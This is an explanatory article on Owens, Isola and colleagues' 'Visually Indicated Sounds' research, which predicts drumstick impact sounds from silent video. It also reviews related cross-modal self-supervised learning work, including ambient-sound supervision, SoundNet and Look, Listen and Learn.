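# Visually Indicated Sounds and Phillip Isola's Early Work on Cross-Modal Learning

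## The task, the researchers and the recordings

Predicting sound from silent video is a problem in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. A program receives a silent video and has to produce a soundtrack that fits. Owens, Isola and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Visually Indicated Sounds*, using videos of a drumstick hitting objects. In one clip, the stick hits a cushion. The program has to place the sound at the moment of contact and make it a low thud, rather than the higher click the stick would make on a wooden railing. It works only from the frames, without being told what a cushion is.

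"Visually Indicated Sounds" is part of a body of research on learning across the senses. Its second author, Phillip Isola, later became known for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, the claim that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. How far the drumstick experiment anticipates that claim depends on what the experiment did.

### Labels and soundtracks

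Pictures and sound are two *modalities*, which *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as ways of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon. Its examples include audio from a microphone, images from a camera, and force and vibration from a touch sensor. Language is also a modality, though it is further removed from any sensor. A video with sound records a drumstick strike in two modalities.

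A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The network turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector), and each layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one. Each of these lists is a *representation* of the input, and researchers also call the numbers in it *features*. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Isola said that a good representation makes later problems easy to solve, but that every representation is good at some things and bad at others. He gave the example of a network trained on pictures of coloured shapes. Its deeper layers were better at telling triangles from squares but worse at telling colours apart, because colour can already be read directly from the raw pixels.

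The standard network for images in 2015 was the *convolutional network*. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes its central layer as a small set of weights that slides across the image, so that each output depends only on nearby pixels and the same detector works everywhere in it. Each layer builds on the one before it. According to MIT's *Representation Learning* course notes, early layers respond to edges and colours, middle layers to textures and parts of objects, and the deepest layers to whole objects and scenes.

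Training such a network from scratch takes a lot of data. Researchers usually reduce this need by *pretraining* the network on one large task and then adapting it to the task they care about, which takes far fewer examples. Isola gives the example of a music company that trains a network to recognise genres, then later keeps most of it and retrains only the last step to predict which songs a listener will like. In vision, pretraining usually used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people had sorted by what they show.

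*Self-supervised learning* tries to train networks without the human labelling that ImageNet depends on. With human labels, a person might mark a photograph of a railing as "metal", and training adjusts the network's weights until it guesses "metal" from the photograph. With a video of someone hitting the railing, training can adjust the weights in the same way until the network's guess about the sound resembles the soundtrack. The soundtrack is the training target, and it comes with the recording, so no one has to label anything. When the target belongs to a different modality from the input, as here, the method is called *cross-modal supervision*. Andrew Owens, the paper's lead author, later used the same contrast to teach the idea. The slides for University of Michigan's *Lecture 15* start with human labels such as "soft", "crinkly" and "plastic", then replace them with a second sense.

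### Gulls and drumsticks

A soundtrack can train a vision system only to the extent that the images contain information about the sound. Owens and colleagues distinguished two ways in which they might. Some sounds are statistically associated with a scene, as the cries of gulls are with a beach, even if the gulls are out of frame. Others are caused by an event the viewer can see, such as a mug landing on a saucer. The researchers called the second kind *visually indicated sounds* and limited the paper to them. This excludes much of what a microphone picks up. In June 2016, Owens told MIT News, in *Artificial intelligence produces realistic sounds that fool humans*, that wind and humming laptops fill any given moment with sounds unrelated to what one is looking at.

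People who build video-to-audio systems still use roughly this criterion, and ordinary footage often fails it. For *FoleyBench*, Dixit, Saito and colleagues (2025) wanted test clips with a visible sound source and no speech or music. They filtered the most widely used existing test set and reported that sound and picture match poorly in 74% of its clips. But that figure includes the 65% of clips that the first filter rejected, and that filter checks only for speech and music. About a quarter of the remaining clips then failed the check for a visible cause. Even so, anyone who wants thousands of clean recordings of impacts has good reason to make their own.

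"Visually Indicated Sounds" gives several motives for the task. One comes from developmental psychology. Infants poke and prod objects, and the resulting sounds may help them form an intuitive physics. The parallel is loose, because an infant chooses what to hit, while the network only receives recordings of other people hitting things. Another motive comes from film. In the 1920s, Jack Foley and his collaborators crumpled paper and snapped lettuce to add sound effects to silent pictures, and studios have employed people to make effects by hand ever since. A program that supplied impact sounds would automate part of this work.

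The third motive matters most for what follows. The stiffness and density of an object affect the sound it makes when struck, so a system that predicts the sound has to learn something about the material. Earlier work on recognising materials trained programs on material names. Owens and colleagues withheld the names and asked whether a system would still learn about materials by learning to predict sounds. MIT News reported a similar hope that robots could look at a sidewalk and tell, before stepping, that the cement is hard and the grass is soft.

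### Six authors

Owens, rather than Isola, led the work while a PhD student at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and he went on to work at length on sound and touch. The version in the proceedings of the 2016 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (Owens, Isola and colleagues, 2016) lists Isola second, followed by Josh McDermott, Antonio Torralba, Edward Adelson and William Freeman. The last four were MIT professors, and Freeman also had a post at Google Research. The paper also reflects earlier research by other members of the group. Its representation of sound follows a method that McDermott and Eero Simoncelli had used to synthesise sound textures, and Adelson had already published on how people and machines recognise materials.

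Isola had just finished a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. According to his home page, Adelson supervised him, and he then moved to Berkeley to work with Alexei Efros, spent a year at OpenAI and returned to MIT as a professor. A 2025 profile from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives his thesis topic as perceptual grouping, which is how people and machines come to treat separate parts of an image as one object. The thesis approached grouping through co-occurrence, which links it to the later work more closely than sound does. Isola also kept collaborating with Torralba and Freeman, and their textbook, *Foundations of Computer Vision* (2024), took more than ten years to produce.

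### The Greatest Hits recordings

The team named its dataset *Greatest Hits*. It holds 977 videos, each about 35 seconds long, in which the researchers hit, scratch or poke objects with a drumstick. They recorded 46,577 actions, of which about 69% are hits and 31% scratches. Indoor scenes make up 64% of the videos and include metal, plastic and cloth, while the outdoor scenes include grass, leaves and other materials that scatter or bend. The researchers filmed over several months, at locations that included two parks and a cemetery.

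The researchers chose a drumstick for two reasons. It makes sounds in a consistent way, so differences between recordings come more from the object than from the stick. It is also thin enough to leave the object in view, so the camera can catch what the paper calls the *reaction*, such as a cushion denting or gravel scattering. A robot arm would have struck more evenly, but people with sticks could collect far more impacts in real places, quickly and cheaply. The resulting sample is narrow, with a handful of people swinging two hickory sticks, mostly in close-up, so good results on these videos show only how well a model handles drumstick impacts.

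The researchers found the impacts using the sound alone. A program reduced background noise, looked for sudden peaks in loudness, merged peaks that were close together and kept the remaining ones at least a quarter of a second apart. This works for a short, sharp knock but often fails for a splash, which has no single peak.

Online workers labelled about 62% of the impacts in the dataset with the material, the action (hit or scratch), the reaction and the spot where the stick landed. The researchers used these labels only to analyse what the network had learned, and trained it on raw video and audio. The workers watched silent videos so the sound could not influence them, but this meant they had to identify materials by sight. Where three or more people labelled the same impact, 87.6% of the material labels agreed with the majority. Workers confused grass with dirt 8% of the time and with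 leaves equally often. The researchers merged some categories that workers often confused, such as concrete with rock and cardboard with paper, leaving 17 categories.

Researchers still work with the recordings, which are free to use. In *MMAudio-LABEL*, Tateishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used them to test a Sony system that generates a soundtrack for silent video and labels the sound events in it at the same time.

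### From waveform to cochleagram

A microphone delivers a waveform, w(t), which swings up and down thousands of times a second. The network in the paper never predicts it directly. It predicts a coarser picture called a *cochleagram*, after the cochlea of the inner ear, which charts how much energy the sound has in each band of frequencies from moment to moment. For band n, with filter fₙ, the formula is

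$$s_n = D\big(\,\left|(w * f_n) + jH(w * f_n)\right|\,\big)^{c}, \qquad c = 0.3$$

and it is easiest to read from the inside out.

The term w ∗ fₙ is the waveform after the filter fₙ has removed everything outside one frequency band. The 40 band-pass filters are spaced to follow the ear's resolution, which is finer at low pitches than at high ones. A low-pass filter and a high-pass filter cover the frequencies below and above them, making 42 bands in total.

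The output of each filter still oscillates, and the next step replaces the oscillation with its outline, or *envelope*. H is the Hilbert transform, which shifts every component of a signal by a quarter of a cycle, and j is the imaginary unit. The Hilbert transform of a steady tone, A cos ωt, is A sin ωt, and the magnitude of A cos ωt + jA sin ωt is √(A² cos² ωt + A² sin² ωt), which equals A. The envelope of a steady tone is therefore flat, while the envelope of a knock rises steeply and then decays.

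D stands for downsampling, which here keeps 90 values a second, about three for each frame of video. Raising the result to the power 0.3 compresses the range, so a value a thousand times larger than another ends up only about eight times larger, and quiet details remain noticeable beside loud ones. Half a second of sound becomes a grid of 42 by 45, or 1,890 numbers. Averaged over many impacts, these grids differ by material. For instance, the sound of hitting cloth has more of its energy at low frequencies than the sound of hitting rock.

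Before training a network to predict sounds, the researchers checked whether different materials sound different enough to tell apart. They trained a linear classifier, which can only weight the numbers in a cochleagram and add them up, to identify the material from the recorded sound, using 260 impacts of each material. Its accuracy was 45.8%, averaged over the materials so that common ones did not dominate, compared with 5.9% for guessing among the 17 materials.

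A single knock narrows the possibilities a good deal, but the classifier is still wrong more often than right. Its mistakes are mostly ones a listener might make. Owens's Michigan slides list the common confusions as cloth with paper, dirt with grass, and rock with tile. A better classifier might extract more from the sound, so 45.8% is a lower bound on how well the sound identifies the material. Tateishi and colleagues got 40.6% from an audio classifier on the same 17 materials, and 61.0% from their own system, which uses only the silent video. Their test set of 187 short clips and their scoring differ from the original, so neither figure is directly comparable with 45.8%. They also trained their system on the material labels. The workers assigned those labels by looking, which may favor a system that uses video over one that uses sound.

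For Owens and colleagues, this result justified the project. If impact sounds carry this much information about materials, then a program that learned to predict them accurately from images would have implicit knowledge of materials. Accuracy matters here because a program could produce a convincing generic thud for every soft object without distinguishing a carpet from a cushion.

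## Predicting the sound of a drumstick from silent video

Owens and colleagues used a neural network to predict a cochleagram from the video frames, and a separate procedure to turn the cochleagram into an audible waveform. For example, the input might be a half-second clip (15 frames) of the stick hitting a cushion. The researchers centered each clip on the peak in loudness, so the network only has to predict the sound of the hit. Finding hits in longer videos is a separate and harder task.

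### From frames to sound features

The images first pass through AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network for sorting ImageNet photographs. The system uses the numbers in AlexNet's second-to-last layer as features, because the last layer would give a category name. To save computation, it computes these features from the colour image only once per clip, using the first frame, which shows the cushion and its surroundings.

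One still image cannot show how the stick is moving, so the system also builds a *spacetime image* for every frame. Instead of red, green and blue, its three channels contain grey versions of the previous, current and next frames, so they differ where the stick or the cushion moves. Many video systems use optical flow instead, which estimates how far each part of the image has shifted, but drumsticks move too fast and soft objects bend too much for good estimates. AlexNet extracts features from both the spacetime image and the colour image, and the combined features form the input for that frame, xₜ.

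A stick just above a cushion may be falling towards it or bouncing off it, so the right sound depends on earlier frames. The system handles this with a *recurrent network*, which carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each moment to the next. The researchers used a common type, the *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which can keep information over many steps. At each step it computes

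$$h_t = \mathcal{L}(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = W h_t + b$$

where 𝓛 combines the new input with the previous hidden state, and W and b are weights that turn the result into sound features, sₜ. There are two LSTM layers, each with a hidden state of 256 numbers. The cochleagram has three time steps for every frame of video, so the program repeats each output of the first layer three times before passing it to the second. The 15 frames thus yield 45 steps of sound.

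To make learning easier, the researchers had the network predict ten numbers per step instead of the cochleagram's 42. They compressed the 42 using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of frequency bands that account for most of the variation. Reversing the compression gives back all 42 numbers. The network also predicted the square root of each envelope value, which reduced the influence of the loudest moments.

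Training compares the prediction with the real soundtrack at every step and adds up the errors:

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho\big(\lVert s_t - \tilde{s}_t \rVert\big), \qquad \rho(r) = \log(\varepsilon + r^2), \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{625}$$

Here s̃ₜ is the true sound and r is the distance between prediction and truth. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when the prediction is perfect. For errors of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, the loss is about −6.4, −4.5, 0 and 4.6. Increasing the error from 1 to 10 adds 4.6 to this loss, whereas it would add 99 to a squared-error loss.

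The slope of the loss, 2r/(ε + r²), drives training. It peaks at 25 when the error r is 0.04, then falls to 2 at an error of 1 and 0.2 at an error of 10. A time step that the network gets badly wrong therefore has little effect on the weights. This suits the task, because some of the recorded sound has no visible cause and will produce large errors regardless. The paper describes the loss as bounding the error at each step, but the loss keeps growing with the error and only its slope is bounded.

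The researchers trained on three quarters of the videos and tested on the rest. They built two main versions of the network. In one, AlexNet started with weights from ImageNet, and training adjusted only its last layers and the LSTM. The other started from scratch and learned only from the drumstick videos.

### Copying a real recording

A cochleagram leaves out a sound's fine oscillations, so the system has to fill them in. One method starts with white noise and adjusts the loudness of each frequency band over time to match the prediction. Because this converts the features into sound quite directly, it is useful for checking what they contain, but the result sounds noisy.

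The method whose results sounded best to people retrieves a real recording. It compares all 1,890 numbers predicted for the clip with the cochleagram of each training impact, then plays the sound of the impact with the smallest sum of absolute differences. For a longer video, Owens told MIT News, the system stitches several such sounds together.

The most convincing "synthesized" sounds are therefore real drumstick sounds that the network chose from other videos. This makes the audio sound natural, but the method can never produce a sound that is missing from the training set.

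### The listening test

Owens and colleagues tested the artificial sounds on online workers. In each trial, a participant watched two videos of an impact, one with the recorded sound and one with an artificial soundtrack, and had to pick the real one. Participants first did five practice trials in which they were given the answers. If people couldn't tell an artificial soundtrack from the recording, they would choose it 50% of the time.

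| Source of the artificial soundtrack | How often people took it for the real one |
|---|---|
| Full system | 40.0% |
| Full system without spacetime images | 37.9% |
| Network trained from scratch | 36.5% |
| Full system, with sound shaped from noise | 34.7% |
| Best image matching | 33.8% |
| Network with no memory between steps | 30.0% |
| Random impact sound | 19.8% |

The obvious alternative to predicting sound is image matching, which finds the training image that looks most like the moment of impact and copies its sound. But similar-looking images can be a poor guide to sound. When the researchers chained together the best visual matches in the dataset, the material and the action often changed from one image to the next, and sometimes the images matched mainly because the arms holding the stick looked alike. Even the network trained from scratch beat image matching (p = 0.02), although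 image matching used ImageNet features, which were learned from human labels. The gain from spacetime images was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Participants chose the real sound in 60% of trials and the full system's fake in 40.0%. MIT News reported that they chose the fake "twice as often as a baseline algorithm", which compares that 40.0% with the 19.8% for a random impact sound.

Some materials were exceptions. When the fake sound was shaped from noise, people mistook it for the real one 62% of the time for dirt but only 18% of the time for metal. A fake can't be more accurate than the recording, even if it scores above 50%. Owens and colleagues noticed that people often chose a simple, typical sound, such as a plain thud, when the real one was complex and unusual. Sounds score well in this test when they match people's expectations, which may differ from what the object really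 sounded like.

The researchers therefore also measured the predictions directly. The loudness of the predicted sounds had a correlation of 0.44 with that of the real ones, compared with at most 0.18 for image matching. For the spectral centroid, a rough measure of how high or low a sound is, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.21. In *Temporal Tessellation*, Kaufman, Levi and colleagues (2016) later tried a general-purpose method for matching video clips to sounds, which did worse than the drumstick system on three of four such measures. The drumstick network's correlations are moderate, so it captured broad differences between impacts but missed much of the detail.

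A second listening study tested how much the collection of training recordings limited the results. The program was given the true soundtrack and copied the training recording closest to it. People took this copy for the real sound 46.9% of the time, roughly the most that retrieval from this collection could achieve. The full system, working from silent video, scored 39.6% in the same study, so most of its shortfall came from imperfect prediction rather than from the limits of the collection.

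A random recording of the correct material fooled people 35.4% of the time, significantly less often than the full system, which was not given the material. The system's predicted sounds must therefore have also reflected something else about the impact, such as how the stick moved. When the researchers restricted the system's search to recordings of the correct material, the rate at which it fooled people rose only to 41.8%.

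### What the predictions reveal about materials

A sound can fool a listener without revealing much about the object, so the researchers separately tested for materials. They took the classifier that had identified materials from real sounds with 45.8% accuracy and applied it to the network's predicted sounds. They did the same for the action, the reaction (for example, whether the object bent or scattered) and whether the surface was hard or soft.

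| What the classifier had to identify | Trained from scratch | With ImageNet pretraining | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material (17 categories) | 22.7% | 28.8% | 5.9% |
| Hit or scratch | 68.6% | 66.5% | 50% |
| Reaction | 53.5% | 55.2% | 20% |
| Hard or soft | 66.8% | not reported | 50% |

This test is stricter than the usual evaluation of a self-supervised network, in which researchers train a new classifier on the network's internal features. That classifier can adapt to whatever features the network has learned. If a network predicted the same odd squeak for every piece of wood, a new classifier would learn to associate that squeak with wood. The classifier in this experiment had learned only from real recordings, so it could recognise wood only if the predicted sound resembled that of real wood.

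Visually Indicated Sounds used the network trained from scratch because one pretrained on ImageNet's human labels might already distinguish materials before it was trained on sound. Without pretraining, anything the network learned about materials came from the pairing of video and sound. Its 22.7% result is the best evidence for the paper's central claim, since the network was given no material names and still did almost four times better than chance. Pretraining raised the figure to 28.8%, which suggests that human labels supplied information that the drumstick videos had not.

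The model still learned only a modest amount. The classifier was about twice as accurate on real sounds as on predicted ones. The robot Owens hoped for would also need far better hardness predictions to walk safely, since the model's would be wrong for roughly one surface in three.

Owens and colleagues also ran the more usual test, training a classifier on the network's internal visual features. The features learned from the sound in several hundred drumstick videos gave about 30% accuracy for materials, compared with 42.0% for AlexNet's features, which were learned from a million labelled ImageNet photographs.

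### Where sight and sound go wrong

The visual classifier and the sound classifier made different mistakes. The sound classifier sometimes confused paper with cloth, because cardboard and cushions both make low-pitched sounds when struck. The visual classifier could tell these materials apart, but it was more likely to confuse rocks with leaves. Rocks and leaves sound very different but often appear in the same outdoor scene, and an image of the whole scene does not make clear which one the stick has hit.

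Combining vision and sound helps because their errors differ. ImageNet features of the whole image gave 42.0% accuracy, and adding the real sound raised this to 48.2%. The researchers then added a close crop around the point of impact, which workers had marked. This raised accuracy to 52.9% for vision alone and 59.4% for vision with sound. Much of the visual classifier's error evidently came from failing to find the right part of the image, but sound still added 6.5 percentage points when the crop was provided.

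The sound-prediction network may misidentify the material the stick has hit, or identify it correctly but predict a sound too unlike the real one for the classifier to recognise.

Some sounds cannot be determined from video alone. A stick hitting a pile of leaves also moves the dirt, stones or twigs underneath, which the camera may not show. The network tends to predict a typical rustle, which often satisfies listeners but may not match the recording. Splashing water caused a different problem. Its sound is made up of many small, irregular events, so copying one whole recording works poorly.

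Timing was another weakness. The researchers trained a version of the network on clips of about two seconds, then ran it on full-length videos without marking where the hits were. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within a tenth of a second of a real impact. The *average precision*, which is high only when a system detects most of the impacts with few false detections, was 43.6%. Without spacetime images it fell to 21.6%, so motion information mattered far more here than in the listening test, where every clip had the hit in the middle. When the stick moved erratically, the system often missed hits or added false ones.

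### Video-to-sound systems in 2025 and 2026

Current systems generate new audio instead of copying recordings. *MMAudio* (Cheng, Ishii and colleagues, 2024) uses flow matching, in which a network learns to transform random noise step by step into a compressed form of the soundtrack, guided by the video and, if available, a text description. Training datasets have also grown. Greatest Hits contains about nine and a half hours of video, while Tencent researchers Shan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained *HunyuanVideo-Foley* on about 100,000 hours. Listeners rated its soundtracks between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 on average for sound quality, fit with the content of the video, and timing.

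Developers are also moving towards generating picture and sound together. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) credits the commercial systems Veo 3.1, from Google, and Sora 2, from OpenAI, with showing that this could work. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced synchronized dialogue and sound effects, though the company withdrew the Sora product in April 2026. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced a model that produces up to 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass. Adding sound to existing video remains useful. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Audio 1.5* (2026) describes an audio model, released on 30 November, that can generate dialogue, music and effects for a video and uses visible contact between objects as a cue for brief sound effects.

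Later models generate better sound, but it is still unclear how well they infer materials from video. In *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation*, Li, Gururani and colleagues (2026) filmed pairs of household events that differed in one respect, such as the material of an object or how full a jar was, and checked whether the generated sound changed in the right direction. The best model they tested scored only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 that also accounts for timing and general plausibility. Most models did better with a written caption, and the researchers concluded that the models take much of their information about physical properties from the text. They did not test Owens and colleagues' network, which used no captions, so their results do not show whether it would have responded better to a change of material.

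Greatest Hits is still in use, mainly as a specialised test. *FoleyGRAM* (2025) calls it a "well-known and widespread benchmark" and uses it for both training and testing. Cheng and colleagues did not train on the dataset but used 244 of its videos to test the timing of their sounds. Shan and colleagues instead used collections with a wider range of sounds. Tateishi and colleagues trained a version of MMAudio on Greatest Hits, including the times of the impacts, and reached an average precision of 91.6% for detecting hits in silent video. They allowed the same margin of error as the 2016 test, a tenth of a second, but used different clips, so the figure is only loosely comparable with the original 43.6%.

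## Using everyday sound to teach a network to see

The drumstick researchers filmed their own videos so that every sound would have a visible cause. Sounds in ordinary video may have no visible cause, but there is far more of it. In *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning*, Owens, Wu and colleagues (2016) trained a vision network on the soundtracks of Flickr videos. McDermott, Torralba and Freeman worked on both papers. Isola did not co-author the second, but he is thanked in its acknowledgements for discussions. The team wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict the sound of a scene would also learn to recognise what is in the picture. They had no use for the predicted sounds themselves.

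### The argument and its weak points

Cross-modal supervision is based on the idea that sights and sounds often have a common cause. A passing car, for example, produces both an image and engine noise. The soundtrack therefore carries information about the picture and can serve as a training target that needs no human labeling. To predict the sound, a network has to detect what is causing it. The features it learns, such as a car detector, should then help with other tasks.

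The source of a video's sound is often out of view. *Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017), which also used Flickr videos for training, lists camera operators talking, narrators, hidden sources and music added in editing. Visible things may also be silent, such as a dog that isn't barking.

Sound can serve as a training target without human labels, but it can also be a coarse one. Wind noise is good evidence that a scene is outdoors but indicates little else, so a network might score well by separating indoor from outdoor scenes without learning to recognise any objects.

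The step from predicting a sound to inferring its cause is the weakest in the argument. A network can predict a sound from anything in the picture that correlates with it, including accidents of recording and editing. Even a network that does find the causes might learn features that are useless for other tasks, and only experiments can show whether they are useful.

### Cows, vowels and lips

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Learning Sight from Sound*, an extended version of the ambient-sound paper, Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017) credit Virginia de Sa's "seminal" work of 1994. In *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data*, de Sa pointed out that a cow does not come with the label "cow" but often comes with a moo. A program could therefore train one classifier for sight and one for sound, using each one's output as the label for the other. De Sa called this "self-supervised"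 learning.

The algorithm tries to minimise disagreement. In the simplest case there are two classes, and each sense measures a single number, x₁ or x₂. Each classifier places a boundary, b₁ or b₂, and assigns a class according to which side of it the number falls. The quantity to minimise is how often the two classifiers disagree:

$$E(b_1,b_2) = \Pr\{x_1<b_1,\ x_2>b_2\} + \Pr\{x_1>b_1,\ x_2<b_2\}$$

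Two classifiers that give every input the same label never disagree, so the algorithm has to settle in a local minimum that avoids this useless solution.

De Sa's test used only speech. Both classifiers received measurements from the same collection of ten spoken vowels, standing in for two senses. When the two classifiers always received the same vowel, they got 76% right. When de Sa paired different vowels, so that, for example, one classifier always received "a" when the other received "i", accuracy rose to 79%, close to the 80% that a related algorithm achieved with the true labels. With this pairing, vowels that one classifier found hard to separate tended to come with vowels that the other could separate easily. The drumstick researchers saw a similar benefit when they combined sight and sound. However, de Sa measured accuracy on the training data, so the figures do not show how well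 the classifiers would handle new speakers.

In *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2011), Ngiam, Khosla and colleagues trained a network on real video and sound. The network received only video of a speaker's lips and had to reconstruct both the video and the speech. A classifier using the resulting features identified 64.4% of spoken letters in a silent lipreading test, compared with 54.2% for features learned from video alone. The video-only features came from a shallower network, so sound may not account for the whole gain. Adding lip video to the training did not improve the recognition of speech from sound.

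### Sorting videos by their sound

Owens and Wu's team took random frames from 360,000 Flickr videos, most of them personal recordings. They summarised 3.75 seconds of sound as a list of 502 numbers, using McDermott and Simoncelli's description of sound textures. They could not reuse the drumstick system's target, which followed the sound from moment to moment, because a picture of a crowd can show that people are probably talking, but not when each word begins.

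The list starts with the mean and standard deviation of the energy in each of 32 frequency bands, which makes 64 numbers. Another 320 measure how strongly each band fluctuates at ten different speeds, from once every two seconds to 200 times a second. The next 117 measure how closely neighbouring bands rise and fall together, and the last number is the overall loudness. Surf resembles white noise, so its bands vary more independently of one another than those of speech.

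An algorithm called k-means then sorted the summaries into 30 clusters of similar sounds. One cluster contained mostly quiet indoor scenes with children, another the babble of crowds, and another water and wind. The network, which had the same basic design as AlexNet, was trained from scratch to look at one frame and choose the cluster its sound belonged to. The researchers gave it a single frame because they wanted features that would work on still photographs, and because the movement that makes a sound is often off screen.

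They also trained a second version to predict 30 yes-or-no answers about the sound instead of one cluster. Each answer was whether the sound lay above or below a threshold on one of the main directions in which the summaries vary.

The clustering network chose the right cluster 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for random guessing and 6.6% for always choosing the most common cluster. It still predicted sound poorly, which is unsurprising when so many sources are out of view.

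### What the network learned to detect

The top convolutional layer of the network has 256 units, each responding to a visual pattern wherever it appears in the image. To identify these patterns, Owens and colleagues collected the 60 test images that activated each unit most strongly and masked everything except the regions it responded to. Online workers then said whether the regions showed a common object. If at least 60% of the regions did, the researchers counted the unit as a detector for that object.

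By this measure, 91 of the 256 units were object detectors, although the network was trained without object labels. A network trained on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by people according to scene type, had 117. One trained without labels to track moving objects through video had 72, mostly for "stuff" such as grass and water, and one trained to estimate the camera's movement had 27. The counts depend on the test images. When photographs from two standard collections replaced the Flickr frames, the sound network had 67 detectors and the tracking network had 61, so the sound network's lead shrank from 19 to 6.

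The network's detectors favoured things that make noise. The researchers judged that 49 of the 91 were for objects with a characteristic sound, such as babies and waterfalls, compared with 26 of the 117 in the Places network. They then listened to the clips that produced each detector's strongest responses and heard the object itself in only 43.7% of them. This figure is weak evidence against the common-cause premise because it includes the 42 detectors for objects with no characteristic sound. For the other 49, the object was audible in 81.2% of clips. The rate for the whole collection is probably lower, since these were the clips with the strongest responses.

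The network also learned from looser correlations between sight and sound. Owens and colleagues noted in the extended version that fireworks usually appeared with the sound of wind or people talking rather than explosions. What such a network learns to see also depends on what people choose to film. When they retrained the network on AudioSet, which contains a lot of music, it developed many detectors for musical instruments.

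The researchers next tested whether the features would help with other tasks. They trained linear classifiers on them to recognise the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, and the 397 types of scene in another set, SUN397. The VOC scores are average precision, averaged over the 20 categories and expressed out of 100. All the scores below use features from the last pooling layer of each network.

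| What the network learned to predict | Objects (VOC 2007) | Scenes (SUN397) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, as 30 yes-or-no answers | 46.7 | 22.5% |
| Sound, as one of 30 clusters | 45.8 | 22.9% |
| Sound spectrum at a single instant | 44.0 | 19.5% |
| Hand-made visual textures | 37.5 | 15.2% |
| Relative position of image patches | 46.7 | 22.4% |
| Colours of a grey image (added in 2017) | 48.3 | 20.3% |
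| Human labels for objects (ImageNet) | 65.6 | 34.0% |
| Human labels for scenes (Places) | 63.2 | 42.1% |

In the 2016 comparison, the better sound network matched the best other label-free method at recognizing objects, but both fell far short of the network trained on ImageNet. These are average results, and the gap between the sound and ImageNet features varied widely by category. For people, the sound features scored 85 and the ImageNet features 91. For dogs, the scores were 28 and 70, even though dogs also make sounds. Many of the sound clusters correspond to speech, which probably explains the strong result for people.

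The advantage also shrank when the researchers used the trained network only as a starting point for a full object detector, which they then trained further with labels. The detector scored 44.1 when it started from the sound network, 41.3 from a well-chosen random start, and 57.1 from a network trained on ImageNet.

### Why a network cannot simply copy a sound

The paper's anonymous reviewers suggested a way to check whether sound mattered or whether any rough grouping of the images would have produced equally good features. The researchers replaced each sound summary with a *texton histogram*, a list of 512 numbers describing the small visual textures in the image, then clustered the histograms and trained the same kind of network to predict the cluster. This network scored 37.5 on objects, against 45.8 for the one trained on sound clusters, and 15.2% on scenes, against 22.9%. Few of its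 units responded to objects, and most of the patterns they picked out were again grass and water.

This control is the most informative result in the paper because the two networks differed in little besides their training target. A texton histogram is computed from the same pixels the network receives as input, so the network can reach a low error by learning to approximate that calculation, without grouping images by anything more meaningful than texture.

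Suppose one video shows a beach at noon and another shows a different beach at dusk, from another angle, with people in front of the water. The pixels have little in common, but the waves sound much the same, so both videos fall into the same sound cluster. To predict that cluster from either picture, the network has to respond to something the two share, such as water or sand, and disregard the light, the camera angle and the people. Sound changes little with any of these, so predicting it pushes the network towards visual features that also change little.

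Still, the control tested only one visual target, which was easy to copy from the input. Colourisation, which Isola helped develop, scored 48.3 on objects, beating sound, though sound kept a small lead on scenes. The colourisation network predicts the colours of a grey image, so its target is visual but absent from the input. The texture network may therefore have done poorly because its answer was visible in the input, rather than because it learned from vision alone. Taking the target from another modality reliably keeps the answer out of the input, but other methods can do so too.

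Targets made without human labels were also less effective than human labels. Owens and colleagues trained a network to predict human sound labels, such as "speech" or "vehicle", for 962,892 AudioSet clips. It scored 55.6 on objects, while the yes-or-no version, trained on the same clips without labels, scored 48.6. The labellers had also watched the videos, so what they saw may have influenced their labels. Even so, the gap suggests that the 30 clusters described sound crudely, and that a better description would have taught the network more.

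### Matching sounds to pictures

*SoundNet* (Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba, 2016) did the reverse, using vision to train a network to recognise sounds. They ran existing object and scene recognition networks on the frames of two million Flickr videos, then trained a new network to reproduce their outputs from the sound alone. A classifier using the new network's features correctly identified 74.2% of clips in a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, compared with 64.5% for the previous best method and 81.3% for people. The videos needed no labels, but the vision networks had been trained on ImageNet and Places, which are labelled by humans.

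In "Look, Listen and Learn", Arandjelović and Zisserman trained a vision network and a sound network together from scratch, without a teacher network. The two networks had to decide whether a frame and a second of sound came from the same moment of the same video or from different videos. They were right 78% of the time on Flickr videos, where chance is 50%, and informal tests suggested that people do only a few points better. The sound features, learned without human labels, scored 79.3% on SoundNet's 50-category test, higher than SoundNet itself.

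Matching tasks are open to the kind of shortcut that threatens the argument. In *Objects that Sound*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) describe one in their own data. They had centred the sound in matching pairs on a video frame, so its timing was always a multiple of 0.04 seconds, but had cut the sound in mismatched pairs at an arbitrary point. The network apparently learned to detect the difference, probably from faint traces of audio compression. Its accuracy was 87.6% with the shortcut and 81.9% without it, yet the network that used the shortcut was 1–2% worse at the task the researchers cared about, finding images and sounds that belong together.

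A legitimate cue can have a similar effect. When the same researchers gave the network motion as well as a still frame, its matching accuracy rose to almost 85%, but its retrieval of images and sounds hardly changed. They suspected that it was linking changes in movement to changes in sound, and so could match the two while learning less about what the objects were.

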